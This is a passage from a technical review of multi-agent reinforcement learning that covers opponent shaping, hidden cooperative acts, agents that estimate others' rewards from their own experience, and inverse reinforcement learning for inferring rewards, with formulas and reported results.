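Measures based on what the leader actually does partly avoid this mistake. If the leader almost never leaves the room, the open door adds little. But these measures also give high scores when the leader is indecisive. Suppose the leader can move in four directions or stay where it is. Far from any apple, it chooses each action with probability 0.2, so the entropy of its choice is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Next to an apple, it moves towards the apple with probability 0.96 and takes each other action with probability 0.01, so the entropy is only 0.22. A helper that maximises the one-step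 measure would therefore prefer to keep the leader away from the apple.

Effective empowerment has a similar problem, because the mutual information between an action and a future state can't exceed the action's entropy. A person who knows exactly what to do next has almost no effective empowerment at that moment, however much good the action will do.

The designer also decides which states count as different. In the pendulum experiment, only the angle of each pendulum counted. If a household robot counted only the rooms a resident could enter, it would place no value on whether the resident could sleep in them. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that maximising choice can produce bad results for the leader. To avoid this, the helper would need some evidence of what the leader wants, such as a reward function inferred from its behaviour.

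### Anticipating how a partner will learn

Opponent shaping is an approach in which an agent considers how its behaviour will change what others learn. The best-known method is Foerster and colleagues' LOLA (2018), short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. An ordinary learner changes its policy's parameters θ₁ to increase its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats its partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

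V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the next learning step it expects its partner to take. The gradient ∇V₂ is the direction in which a change in θ₂ would most increase the partner's return, and η is the step size. The partner's step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose a policy that steers it. If the agent answers defection with defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting becomes less profitable and the partner learns to do it less. Two LOLA agents often learn something close to tit-for-tat, while ordinary learners usually end up defecting.

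The formula contains both θ₂ and V₂, so the original version requires the partner's network parameters and rewards, which is more than any of the social preferences require. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from the partner's observed actions, but it still requires the partner's rewards to calculate V₂. A later method, LOQA (2024), replaces the parameters with an assumption that the partner tends to choose actions with a high long-run value to itself. Estimating those values also requires the partner's rewards.

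Other versions do not use V₂. Model-free opponent shaping, introduced by Lu and colleagues in 2022, treats the partner's learning process as one game in which each move is an entire episode. The agent maximises its own total reward over all these episodes, so it learns from experience how its behaviour changes the partner's. The basic form still takes the partner's current policy as an input, but later versions rely on a memory of past play. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues trained agents that act on long histories of observations, from which they can detect how the other agents have been learning.

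Shaping from histories needs the least information, but to learn it, an agent must repeatedly meet partners that are themselves learning. This requires resetting what the partners have learned, which a developer can do in a simulator but a car can't do to other manufacturers' cars. Shaping can also exploit partners. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model-free shaping agent learned to extort ordinary learners, which did better by cooperating even though most of the gain went to the shaping agent.

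Tang and colleagues used the original LOLA as a baseline in 2026, with mixed results. In Coins, LOLA agents learned to take fewer of each other's coins but didn't stop entirely. In a stag hunt with four agents, they settled for hunting hares. The team had its own method to promote, and its comparisons don't include later versions of shaping.

### Acts that nobody sees

Some cooperative acts are invisible to other agents. In Fishery, for example, an agent never sees its partner decide to leave a young fish. The conditional agents coped with this because they had learned beforehand, from both agents' rewards, what cooperation looked like and what reward it brought. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) tested whether agents can discover such acts for themselves.

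In this task, two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors open. The first agent therefore has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already held it. An agent loses no reward by dropping the key, so this is not a social dilemma.

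Malenfant and Richards tried nine algorithms, including several designed for cooperative teams. Agents trained with any of them opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random, and those trained with several of the algorithms almost completely stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Lack of access to rewards can't explain these failures, because both agents receive the collective reward. The difficulty is connecting that reward with an earlier act that led to it only because the other agent found the key and used it.

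Showing each agent its own previous action helped. Ordinary policy-gradient agents, which have a memory, could then learn that they had dropped the key before the collective reward arrived, and they succeeded much more often than random agents. The specialised algorithms still failed. Success also varied a lot during training, so Malenfant and Richards added a correction inspired by LOLA. Its most stable version uses only the agent's own policy, but the agent must know which part of its reward is collective. The derivation treats the collective reward, a fixed number, as if it changed with the agents' parameters, so the experiments support the correction better than the mathematics does.

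Two versions of LOLA eventually reached similar success rates, but their learning was much less stable. In the overall comparison, they had lower median success than ordinary policy-gradient agents, even though LOLA had access to the other agent's policy.

When the problem is only that others are out of view, an agent can move to where it can see them. *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2023) limits agents to their own partial observations, even in training, and adds a reward for having other agents in view. In the full version, this reward grows when the agent's task performance falls or when it predicts the others' actions badly.

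They tested it in a game in which two agents must each reach a landmark of their own colour but can't see what that colour is, so each relies on the other's messages. With the basic version of the reward, the error in predicting the partner's actions fell from 1.22 to 0.84, which means the probability the agent typically gave the partner's actual action rose from about 29% to 43%. The team's score, which is better the closer it is to zero, improved from −17.4 to −16.8 with the basic version and −16.6 with the full version. An influence reward improved it only to −17.2. Staying close did little to help agents that had no model of their partner.

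Most of the improvement came from the partner reaching its landmark more accurately, presumably because the agent sent it better messages. The agent had a direct reason to send them, because its reward was the average of both agents' results. The partners also had fixed policies, so the agent never had to adapt to a partner that was still learning. In a second game, agents collected apples for themselves and needed a partner only for the heavy ones. The reward for seeing others helped there too, and it also increased the partner's earnings when the partner was altruistic.

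## Judging another agent's situation by one's own rewards

An agent with a social preference needs an estimate of how well other agents are doing, unlike an agent that reciprocates or one that helps by preserving options. If it has no access to the others' rewards, it can still estimate how well they are doing by predicting the rewards it would have received in their place. To do this, it needs its own rewards and a record of what happened to the others.

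### Earlier methods that use the agent as a model of others

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) use an agent's own policy to infer another agent's goal. The policy network takes as input the state of the game, the agent's goal and a guess at the other's goal. After the other agent moves, the agent runs the same network from the other's position with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess to bring the network's prediction closer to the move it saw.

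In one game, two agents collect coins of three colours. Each agent has a colour that the other can't see, and both gain from collecting these two colours and lose from collecting the third. Agents with this method learned to prefer their partner's colour to the third one. Two other kinds of agent predicted about half of their partner's moves correctly but never learned to distinguish the partner's colour from the third. Across three games, agents with this method settled on the other agent's true goal in roughly 60 to 80% of episodes. But in a competitive game, agents that were given the other agent's true goal beat them by a wide margin.

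The method assumes a short, known list of possible goals, a full view of the map, and a partner that would pursue each goal the same way the agent would. It can identify another agent's goal, but it doesn't measure how well that agent is doing.

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, estimate the other agent's prospects directly. Their agent learns ordinary action values Q from its own rewards. It also constructs an imaginary state s̃ in which it and the other agent have switched places. A second network, which chooses the agent's actions, learns to predict

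β · y + (1 − β) · γ maxₐ Q(s̃, a)

where y is the ordinary estimate of the agent's own return and β is its selfishness.

In one experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat, and a collision can harm either of them. The robot learns from its own collisions which positions are dangerous, so a less selfish robot tries not to put the cat in them. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, although they took longer to learn to survive. The researchers wrote the code for switching places by hand, and it used the cat's position even when the robot couldn't see the cat. The maximum in the formula also assumes that the cat would act as the robot would, but this cat moved at random. Bussmann and colleagues expect the approach to work for physical harm but not for rewards that only one kind of agent receives, such as a reward a robot might get for plugging itself into a wall socket.

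Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, allow the two agents to want different things. Suppose the learner collects green pellets and the other agent collects red ones. An additional network changes the state that the other agent observed until the learner, using its own action values, would choose the action that the other agent took. In this case, swapping the two colours is enough. The network minimises

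(1 − δ) · (error in predicting the other's action) + δ · |s − s̃|

where s is the state that the other agent observed and s̃ is the changed one. The second term discourages unnecessary changes. The learner then evaluates s̃ with its own value network and derives the other agent's rewards from the result, using a technique from inverse reinforcement learning.

In two of their games, only the learner could open a door for the other agent. The inferred rewards were similar in both, even though the layouts differed. An earlier method by some of the same researchers had inferred a large positive reward for pressing the door's button in one layout and a slightly negative one in the other.

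EMOTE requires the other agent to have a fixed policy and to share its observations and actions. It infers the other agent's rewards on the learner's own scale, which Senadeera and colleagues consider an advantage because the learner can add the two agents' rewards without rescaling them. But this assumes that the two agents' rewards are comparable, so a pellet counts about as much for the other agent as for the learner, even if the other agent has much more at stake.

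LASE, the gifting method in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, predicts what another agent observes and how it is likely to act, but not its reward. It uses these predictions to judge how well the other agent has treated it. Agent i gives agent j a share of its reward equal to

wᵢⱼ = (Q − Q̄) / [(N − 1)(Qₘₐₓ − Qₘᵢₙ)]

or nothing if this is negative. Q is the return that i expects after everyone's actual actions. Q̄ is the average of this value over all the actions that j could have taken, weighted by how likely i thought each one was, and Qₘₐₓ and Qₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest values among them.

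Suppose there are two agents, i and j, and j has three possible actions, worth 2, 5 and 8 to i. If i considers them equally likely and j takes the best one, i gives away (8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or half, of its reward. If i had been certain that j would take this action, i would give nothing, so a perfectly predictable helper receives nothing from i.

In Cleanup, one of four LASE agents did all the cleaning, earning nothing from the environment but receiving the most gifts. The group had an equality score of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents that maximised everyone's total reward. Predicting the others' actions contributed little to cooperation. When the agents treated all actions as equally likely instead, their collective return was not much lower, but they gave away 46% of their rewards in Cleanup instead of 35%. Gifts also require a way to give another agent reward that its learning algorithm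 will count, which an agent can't obtain by watching.

### A model of one's own reward

Mohamed and colleagues keep the idea of judging others by one's own experience, but apply it to individual rewards. Agent i trains a network fᵢ to predict its own reward from a transition, by minimising

½ · E[(fᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ′) − rᵢ)²]

where oᵢ is what the agent observed, aᵢ is what it did and oᵢ′ is what it observed next. It then applies the same network to the transitions of each other agent j:

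r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

In the self-referenced estimate, if j's transition shows j eating an apple, i predicts a reward of about 1 because i has received about 1 for apples itself. The network can process j's observations because the environment centres each observation on the agent it belongs to.

An agent that specialises in cleaning may stop eating apples and forget what they are worth. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own transitions in which it received a nonzero reward, and also trains its network on these. The social preference stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the network learns. Each agent has to evaluate every other agent's transitions, so computation grows with the square of the number of agents.

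The agent keeps running sums of its estimates, as Hughes and colleagues do with true rewards, and uses these sums in one of three preferences. The first is inequity aversion. The second, a benevolent preference, gives the agent extra reward in proportion to the others' average outcome. The third, a form of social value orientation, takes a weighted sum of the agent's own outcome and the others' average.

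A running sum includes only rewards that an agent has already received. An optional look-ahead adds what the agent can expect:

xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + wγVᵢ(oⱼ′), with w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)

Here eᵢⱼ is the running sum, and Vᵢ is i's own critic applied to j's latest observation. The factor w puts the two terms on a similar scale. Suppose γ is 0.99 and γλ is 0.9, so w is 0.1. A harvester with a running sum of 3 leads a cleaner with a running sum of 0 by 3 points. If the critic values the cleaner's position 25 points more than the harvester's, the look-ahead reduces the gap to about 0.5. If it values both positions equally, the gap stays at 3.

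### Two ways to use the estimates

The agent can add the social preference F to its reward, as the methods with reward access do, and learn from rᵢ + F(xᵢ₁, …, xᵢᴺ). This changes both the policy and the critic, so poor estimates affect both.

Alternatively, the agent can leave its reward unchanged and use the estimates to weight its policy updates. An actor-critic agent normally weights each update by the action's advantage over the critic's estimate. Mohamed and colleagues add a similar score for each of the other agents, starting from

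δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ + γVᵢ(oⱼ′) − Vᵢ(oⱼ)

This is positive if j's step went better than i's critic expected. The score also includes later values of δᵢⱼ with decreasing weight, so i's action can get credit for what happens to j afterwards. With the benevolent preference, the weight on i's update is

qᵢᵢ + α · (average of qᵢⱼ over the other agents)

where qᵢᵢ is i's own advantage and qᵢⱼ is its score for agent j, both standardised. In Escape Room, the best setting had α = 3. If pulling the lever has a score of −0.5 for the agent and 0.4 on average for the others, the weight is −0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the agent becomes more likely to pull.

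Inequity aversion works less well in the policy update than in the reward. Being ahead of another agent moves some weight from i's own score to that agent's score, but it doesn't reduce i's reward, so i has no direct reason to stop being ahead. In Escape Room, agents with inequity aversion in the policy update never opened the door, while inequity-averse agents that used the estimates in their reward did. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that preferences that compare agents belong in the reward, and that the policy update is safer for benevolent preferences.

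Weighting updates also produces an agent that doesn't maximise any fixed objective, which makes its goal harder to state. Another drawback is that each agent's action matters less as the group grows, because the formula averages over all the other agents. In Escape Room, the benevolent version achieved at least two thirds of the best possible return in groups of up to ten agents, but none of it with twelve.

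### Comparing estimated and true rewards

For the main experiments, Mohamed and colleagues chose each method's settings using three random seeds, then trained new agents with those settings on eight other seeds. The cleanest comparison is between agents that add the same preference to their reward, without the look-ahead, but use either true or estimated rewards, though their tuned settings can also differ. The table gives these agents' average collective returns.

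| Preference | Rewards | Escape Room | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | True | 17.0 | 1,530 | 657 |
| Benevolent | Estimated | 0.0 | 1,512 | −1,604 |
| Social value orientation | True | 14.9 | 1,405 | 744 |
| Social value orientation | Estimated | 0.0 | 1,357 | 280 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 17.0 | 964 | −1,935 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated | 17.0 | about 680 | about 210 |

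(The estimate of 680 follows from the researchers' remark that the look-ahead doubled the return, which was 1,353 with it.)

Replacing true rewards with estimates made almost no difference for two of the preferences in Cleanup, but the same two failed completely in Escape Room. Agents that never pull the lever never reach an open door, so they never receive the reward that would teach them that reaching it is valuable. Inequity-averse agents avoided this problem, possibly because the penalty for pulling the lever is enough to create a reward gap between agents that pull it and agents that don't.

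The estimates were least useful in Harvest. Returns averaged −1,604 but varied greatly between runs, and only the fining beam can make a return negative. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the reward model is the cause. In this game, it uses features from the policy's image-processing network, which was not trained to recognise rewards, and the fine of 50 dominates what the model learns.

The look-ahead and the weighted updates improved several of these results. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead reached the Escape Room optimum of 17 on all eight seeds, and benevolent agents with weighted updates averaged 15.7. At least one self-referenced method reached the optimum at every group size from two to twelve. In groups of five or more, however, only two or three of the 16 variants came within 10% of it.

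In Cleanup, these changes mainly affected how the agents shared the work and the apples. The next table includes Nash welfare, a geometric mean that penalises unequal returns. Two agents with 100 apples each have a Nash welfare of 100, compared with about 13 if one has 200 apples and the other has none.

| Agents in Cleanup | Collective return | Poorest agent's return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
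| Independent | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| True rewards, benevolent | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| True rewards, inequity-averse | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Estimates in the reward, benevolent | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| Estimates in the update, benevolent | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Estimates in the reward, inequity-averse, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |

Among the benevolent agents with true rewards, the richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of it. When the agents used estimated rewards, inequity aversion and the look-ahead, each ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning (an equal share would be 40%). The fairer group's collective return was about 12% lower, but this difference is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (1,353 ± 93 and 1,530 ± 289).

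The improvement in fairness came from weighting the updates, or from combining inequity aversion with the look-ahead, rather than from the estimates alone. Benevolent agents that used the estimates in the reward divided the apples as badly as agents with true rewards did. Mohamed and colleagues report no results for agents that combined either change with true rewards and a full view of the map, so true rewards might have worked as well or better. The advantage also depends on the size of the group. With three agents in Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents with true rewards had a Nash welfare of 265, slightly above the best self-referenced result of 259.

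In Harvest, true rewards led to clearly higher collective returns. The most productive self-referenced agents collected 416 apples, while agents with two of the true-reward preferences collected 657 and 744. In the group that collected 657, one agent took about 560 of the apples, and Nash welfare was 6, compared with 36 for the self-referenced group. But a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward had a Nash welfare of 42, so high Nash welfare in this game is not evidence that agents care about one another.

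### How exact rewards can mislead an agent

In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents with true rewards did worse than those with estimates and the look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because, judged by true rewards, an agent that has just eaten an apple seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned the river, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents with true rewards stopped eating and the group harvested nothing on any of the tuning seeds, so the researchers had to use a weak penalty.

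However, comparing past rewards before the others' work has led to any probably misleads an inequity-averse agent more than the source of those rewards does. Accurate estimates make a cleaner look just as poor as true rewards do, and without the look-ahead, agents with estimates did worse than agents with true rewards. Wei and colleagues use true rewards but avoid this problem because their preference compares future returns. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their explanation directly.

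However, the look-ahead reduced the benevolent agents' collective return in Cleanup by about 300 apples. These agents receive extra reward when others are likely to do well, so the look-ahead rewards them for benefits that may never arrive.

### Sharing a costly role over time

A group can reach the optimum in Escape Room and still be unfair to some of its agents. Without further changes, the same agents ended up at the lever in every episode. Preferences that reset each episode cannot reflect past sacrifices.

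Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a record of every agent's estimated return, averaged over past episodes. An agent that has been ahead gets less reward for its gains, so it has less reason to go to the door again. In groups of five inequity-averse agents, this raised the poorest agent's average return from −1 to 1.27 and spread the exits across all the agents on every seed, but the collective return fell from 17 to 13.1.

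The loss comes from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step with probability 0.35. If five agents decide independently, exactly three of them pull with probability

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18

which matches the observed frequency. In tests with benevolent agents, a shared ledger of true returns didn't help, and neither did letting the policy see how far ahead or behind an agent had been. The agents had enough information about who had paid in the past but no way to agree on who should pay next. The ledger didn't improve Cleanup either.

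### When agents see only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that could see only a 15 × 15 window of the map in Cleanup and Harvest. Benevolent agents with weighted updates still cooperated. In Cleanup, they collected about 1,280 apples without memory in their networks and 1,725 with it. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected about 1,900 without memory and 2,196 with it, but again left their poorest agent with nothing.

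Inequity aversion with the look-ahead had produced the fairest groups under a full view, but it performed much worse under a partial one. In Cleanup, agents without memory collected no apples, and those with memory collected about 400. The reward estimates were accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The look-ahead was at least partly responsible, since adding it to true rewards also reduced the collective return to zero. The critic has to estimate another agent's prospects from a small window on a different part of the map. A window at the river, for example, may not show how many apples are growing in the field, so an agent that is penalized for being ahead reacts to a gap that may not exist.

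But removing the look-ahead raised the return only to 111, while agents with true rewards and no look-ahead collected 573. The two sets of agents had different settings, so this comparison can't show how much of the remaining shortfall came from the estimates.

In Harvest, benevolent agents with weighted updates collected 646 apples without memory and 482 with it, compared with 187 for independent agents. When Mohamed and colleagues doubled the training time for agents with memory, the benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving but the self-referenced agents hardly changed. The poorest agent in one group with true rewards was then better off than the poorest agent in any self-referenced group.

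Agents still receive one another's transitions during training, so the accurate estimates don't show that an agent could judge the others from its own window. An agent in the apple field would have no transition to evaluate when another agent ate an apple out of view. LASE predicts what the others observe, which might provide some of the missing information, but an agent can't reliably reconstruct events it has no information about.

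### When the same event has different values

When agents get different rewards for the same event, a self-referenced estimate no longer approximates what the other agent received.

Mohamed and colleagues tested this in the version of Cleanup in which two of the five agents get 2 per apple and the other three get 1. The low-value agents underestimate what apples are worth to the high-value agents, and the high-value agents overestimate what apples are worth to the low-value ones. With the same settings as in the earlier experiments, the poorest agent's return was still higher with self-referenced estimates than with true rewards for all three preferences: 101 versus 1 with the benevolent preference, 224 versus 117 with inequity aversion, and 121 versus 16 with social value orientation.

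This doesn't show that misjudging others is harmless, because no method took the different values into account, even those with access to the true rewards. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and got about twice the return. A better test would use a preference that responds to the difference when it is visible, such as inequity aversion with a strong penalty for being ahead. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this test but did not run it.

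Judging others by one's own rewards has one advantage in this situation. Every agent measures everyone's outcome in its own unit, so another agent can't gain by exaggerating its reward, and developers don't have to agree on a scale. If apples are every agent's only source of reward, agents that compare their estimates in effect compare numbers of apples, which may be a reasonable standard of fairness.

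The method misleads when agents rank outcomes differently. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player that prefers red berries and uses its own rewards to judge a player that prefers green will conclude that the other player also benefits more from red. A benevolent player would then have another reason to plant red berries, even though this makes the map worse for the player it is trying to help. Training the reward model to be more accurate would not correct the error, because the model already predicts the observer's own reward correctly.

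The other player's behaviour could reveal the mistake, for example if it walks past red berries to reach green ones. Mohamed and colleagues propose that an agent could start from its own reward model and correct it using what the others do. The current method can't make this correction because it uses the other agent's actions to infer what happened to that agent, but not what that agent is rewarded for.

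## Inferring another agent's reward from its actions

When a player in Allelopathic Harvest walks past red berries to reach green ones, another player can learn something from that behaviour that it can't learn from its own rewards. The observer can use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for good behaviour given a reward function. The observer needs a record of what the other agent did in each situation and an assumption about how well that agent pursues its reward.

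### From choices to rewards

A common assumption is that an agent takes better actions more often, but not always. In state s, it takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′))

where Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects after taking a, the sum runs over all its possible actions, and β now stands for its rationality. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action almost every time. The observer tries out different reward functions, calculates the action values that each would produce, and prefers those that make the recorded choices likely.

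Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B 100 times, taking A 73 times and B 27 times. With two actions, the formula becomes

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = β[Q(A) − Q(B)]

and ln(73/27) is about 1. If the right-hand side equals 1, the record is about 59,000 times as likely as it would be if the agent were indifferent. The 27 choices of B are informative too. If the agent had taken A every time, the observer would know that A was better but not by how much.

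### What unlimited observations leave open

The observed choices let us estimate only the product of the agent's rationality, β, and the difference in value between A and B. If that product is 1, A is worth 1 more than B when β is 1, but only 0.1 more when β is 10. More data would make the estimate of the product more precise but wouldn't separate the two factors. The reward function is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited observations wouldn't single it out. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same problem in games, where a very rational agent playing for low stakes behaves exactly like a very irrational one playing for high stakes.

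Virk and colleagues, who study two-player zero-sum games, resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the observer knows the overall size of the reward function's parameters. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated rewards are all off by the same factor, so their relative sizes are still correct. This held in simulations where the assumed size was ten times too large or too small. Relative sizes are enough to predict which of two outcomes an agent prefers, but not to compare rewards between agents, because using the same overall size for every agent, like rescaling reported rewards, assumes that their stakes are equal.

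In episodes of fixed length, a constant added to every reward cancels out of the formula too. A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The reward function

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

makes the same behaviour optimal as r does. Suppose Φ is 10 at the river in Cleanup and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.99. Under r′, an agent gets an extra 9.9 for arriving at the river, loses 0.1 for every step it stays there, and loses 10 for leaving. If it arrives and stays for good, the additions come to

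9.9 − 0.1 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0

and they also come to 0 if it leaves. They therefore never affect the agent's choices, but they give a very different picture of how well a cleaner is doing at each step.

Observing the agent under a second discount factor or in a second environment can rule out such additions. If the same agent had a discount factor of 0.5, arriving at the river and staying there would add 9.8 in total, so r′ would predict many more trips to the river than r. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, for agents that choose in the noisy way described above, an observer can recover the rewards up to a constant by watching the agent under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

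*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition that the two environments must meet. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when a pair of environments fails to meet it. The observer can't rule out an altered reward function if one potential in the first environment and another in the second both turn the true reward function into it.

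### When the observed agents respond to one another

When there are several agents, each agent's behaviour also depends on what the others do. An agent in Harvest that leaves a ripe apple alone may not want it, or may be preserving the patch or avoiding another agent's fining beam. The observer therefore has to explain all the agents' behaviour together, usually by assuming that they have reached some kind of equilibrium.

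Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with Nash equilibrium. They define the feasible reward set as all the combinations of reward functions, one for each agent, under which the observed policies form such an equilibrium. For every agent i, every state and every alternative policy πᵢ′, a feasible combination satisfies

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

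where πᵢ is the agent's observed policy, π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' observed policies and Vᵢ is the agent's expected return. (The published definition has a strict inequality, but their examples allow ties.)

This set can be very large. Suppose an observer watches two players who always hunt stag. The table gives three games that explain this behaviour, with player 1's payoff listed first. The first game is a stag hunt, and the other two are Freihaut and Ramponi's examples.

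| Player 1 and player 2 hunt | Stag hunt | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag and stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag and hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare and stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare and hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the stag hunt, two hare hunters would also have no reason to switch. In the first alternative, hunting stag is best whatever the other player does. In the second, one player can hunt hare indefinitely and leave the other worse off, because the other would lose even more by switching. An observer that has seen only two stag hunters can't tell these games apart, so it can't predict what either player would do with a different partner.

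Freihaut and Ramponi consider admitting only reward functions that fit every equilibrium of the original game. This would require knowing all the equilibria, but the observer sees only one, and computing even a single Nash equilibrium is intractable in general Markov games.

Their other solution is to assume that all the agents choose noisily. In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent follows the formula for noisy choice given earlier, with its action values averaged over the other agents' policies. Every action then has a nonzero probability, so the observer also sees how often the agents choose actions other than the best one.

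In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, player 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and player 2, who is twice as rational, 89% of the time. Suppose the observer knows that β is 0.5 and 1 respectively, and that the game is symmetric. It can then write one equation for each player's frequencies and solve the pair. Hunting stag is worth about 3 more than hunting hare if the partner hunts stag, and about 1 less if the partner hunts hare. This rules out both alternatives in the table. (Their published solution has a sign error, corrected here.)

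Freihaut and Ramponi treat the quantal response equilibrium of a game as unique. It is unique in two-player zero-sum games and whenever choices are noisy enough, but nearly rational players in a stag hunt can settle on hunting either stags or hares. Assuming noisy choice therefore reduces the problem of multiple equilibria but doesn't always remove it.

The observer also learns only how much better one of a player's own actions is than another, not how much the player benefits from its partner's actions. An agent needs to know about this benefit to help the player. If the player earned an extra 100 whenever its partner hunted stag, its behaviour in a single round would be the same, because it can't choose its partner's action. Likewise, in a prisoner's dilemma, an observer can learn how much a player gains by defecting, but not how much it would benefit if the other player cooperated. In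 a game with many steps, the observer may be able to infer this benefit if the player makes an extra effort to obtain it.

Freihaut and Ramponi show that, in general, the observer can recover only the reward for each of an agent's actions averaged over the other agents' actions. If two players have five actions each, a player's policy provides four independent probabilities in each state, but its reward function has 25 values there. The problem becomes solvable if rewards are separable, meaning they are the sum of one term for each player's action. Freihaut and Ramponi find that separable rewards in zero-sum games are identifiable up to a constant.

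Inference also requires more observations when the agent rarely uses some actions. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the rarest action's probability, so if that probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound increases by a factor of 10,000.

Some recent methods allow for more than one possible reward function. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which behaviour determines the reward function of a Markov game, and constructs a set of feasible reward functions when the conditions fail. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for analysing recorded social behaviour, looks for rewards under which the actions agents took score better than those they didn't take. The paper does not claim that these are the true rewards.

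### Learning rewards by imitation

For larger games, the standard baseline comes from *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019). It builds on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a single-agent method which assumes that the probability of a sequence of actions grows exponentially with its total reward. Fitting this model directly requires summing over every possible sequence, and with five possible actions at each of 1,000 steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences.

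Yu and colleagues avoid the sum by training two networks against each other for each observed agent. One is an imitator that tries to behave like the agent. The other is a discriminator that tries to distinguish the agent's recorded behaviour from the imitator's. It estimates the probability that a step came from the recording as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

where q is the probability that the imitator would have taken the same action, and f is a learned score. The imitator learns from the reward f − ln q, so it tries to take actions with high scores without becoming too predictable. As the imitator improves, the discriminator has to base its score on what the recorded agent is really pursuing. The score has the form

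f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

so that h can absorb potential shaping and g is left as the estimated reward. To handle several agents, Yu and colleagues assume a type of equilibrium in which agents take turns making noisy best responses to the others' actions. They fix the agents' rationality at 1.

The method was tested with 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each. In one task, three agents cooperated to reach three landmarks. The recorded agents had an average return of −43.2, and agents acting at random averaged −391.3. Agents trained with the method to imitate the recorded ones averaged −47.5, compared with −52.8 for an earlier method that imitates without estimating rewards. In a competitive task, in which one agent tries to keep another from reaching its target, the estimated rewards correlated with the two agents' true rewards at 0.72 and 0.67.

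Multiplying the estimates by a positive factor or adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. The correlation therefore shows whether the method identifies which outcomes an agent prefers, but not whether one agent has more at stake than another or is better off. The method also has to run the imitators in the environment, so an observer with only a recording would need a simulator.

### Why one group can hide altruism

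Another difficulty is that the observed agents may care about one another. An agent that cleans the river may get a reward for cleaning, or it may want the others to have apples. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate these explanations. They assume that agent i, in a group of n agents, maximises

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σₖ rₖ(s, aₖ)

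where the sum runs over the other agents in the group. The intrinsic reward rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, and λᵢ is its altruism level. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and one with a negative λ tries to harm them. If every agent has λ = −1, the game is zero-sum. If every agent has λ = n − 1, they all have the same objective.

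The model assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards all its partners and that its intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action. It also assumes that the observed agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, so only the observer lacks access to other agents' reward functions, the most demanding kind of information.

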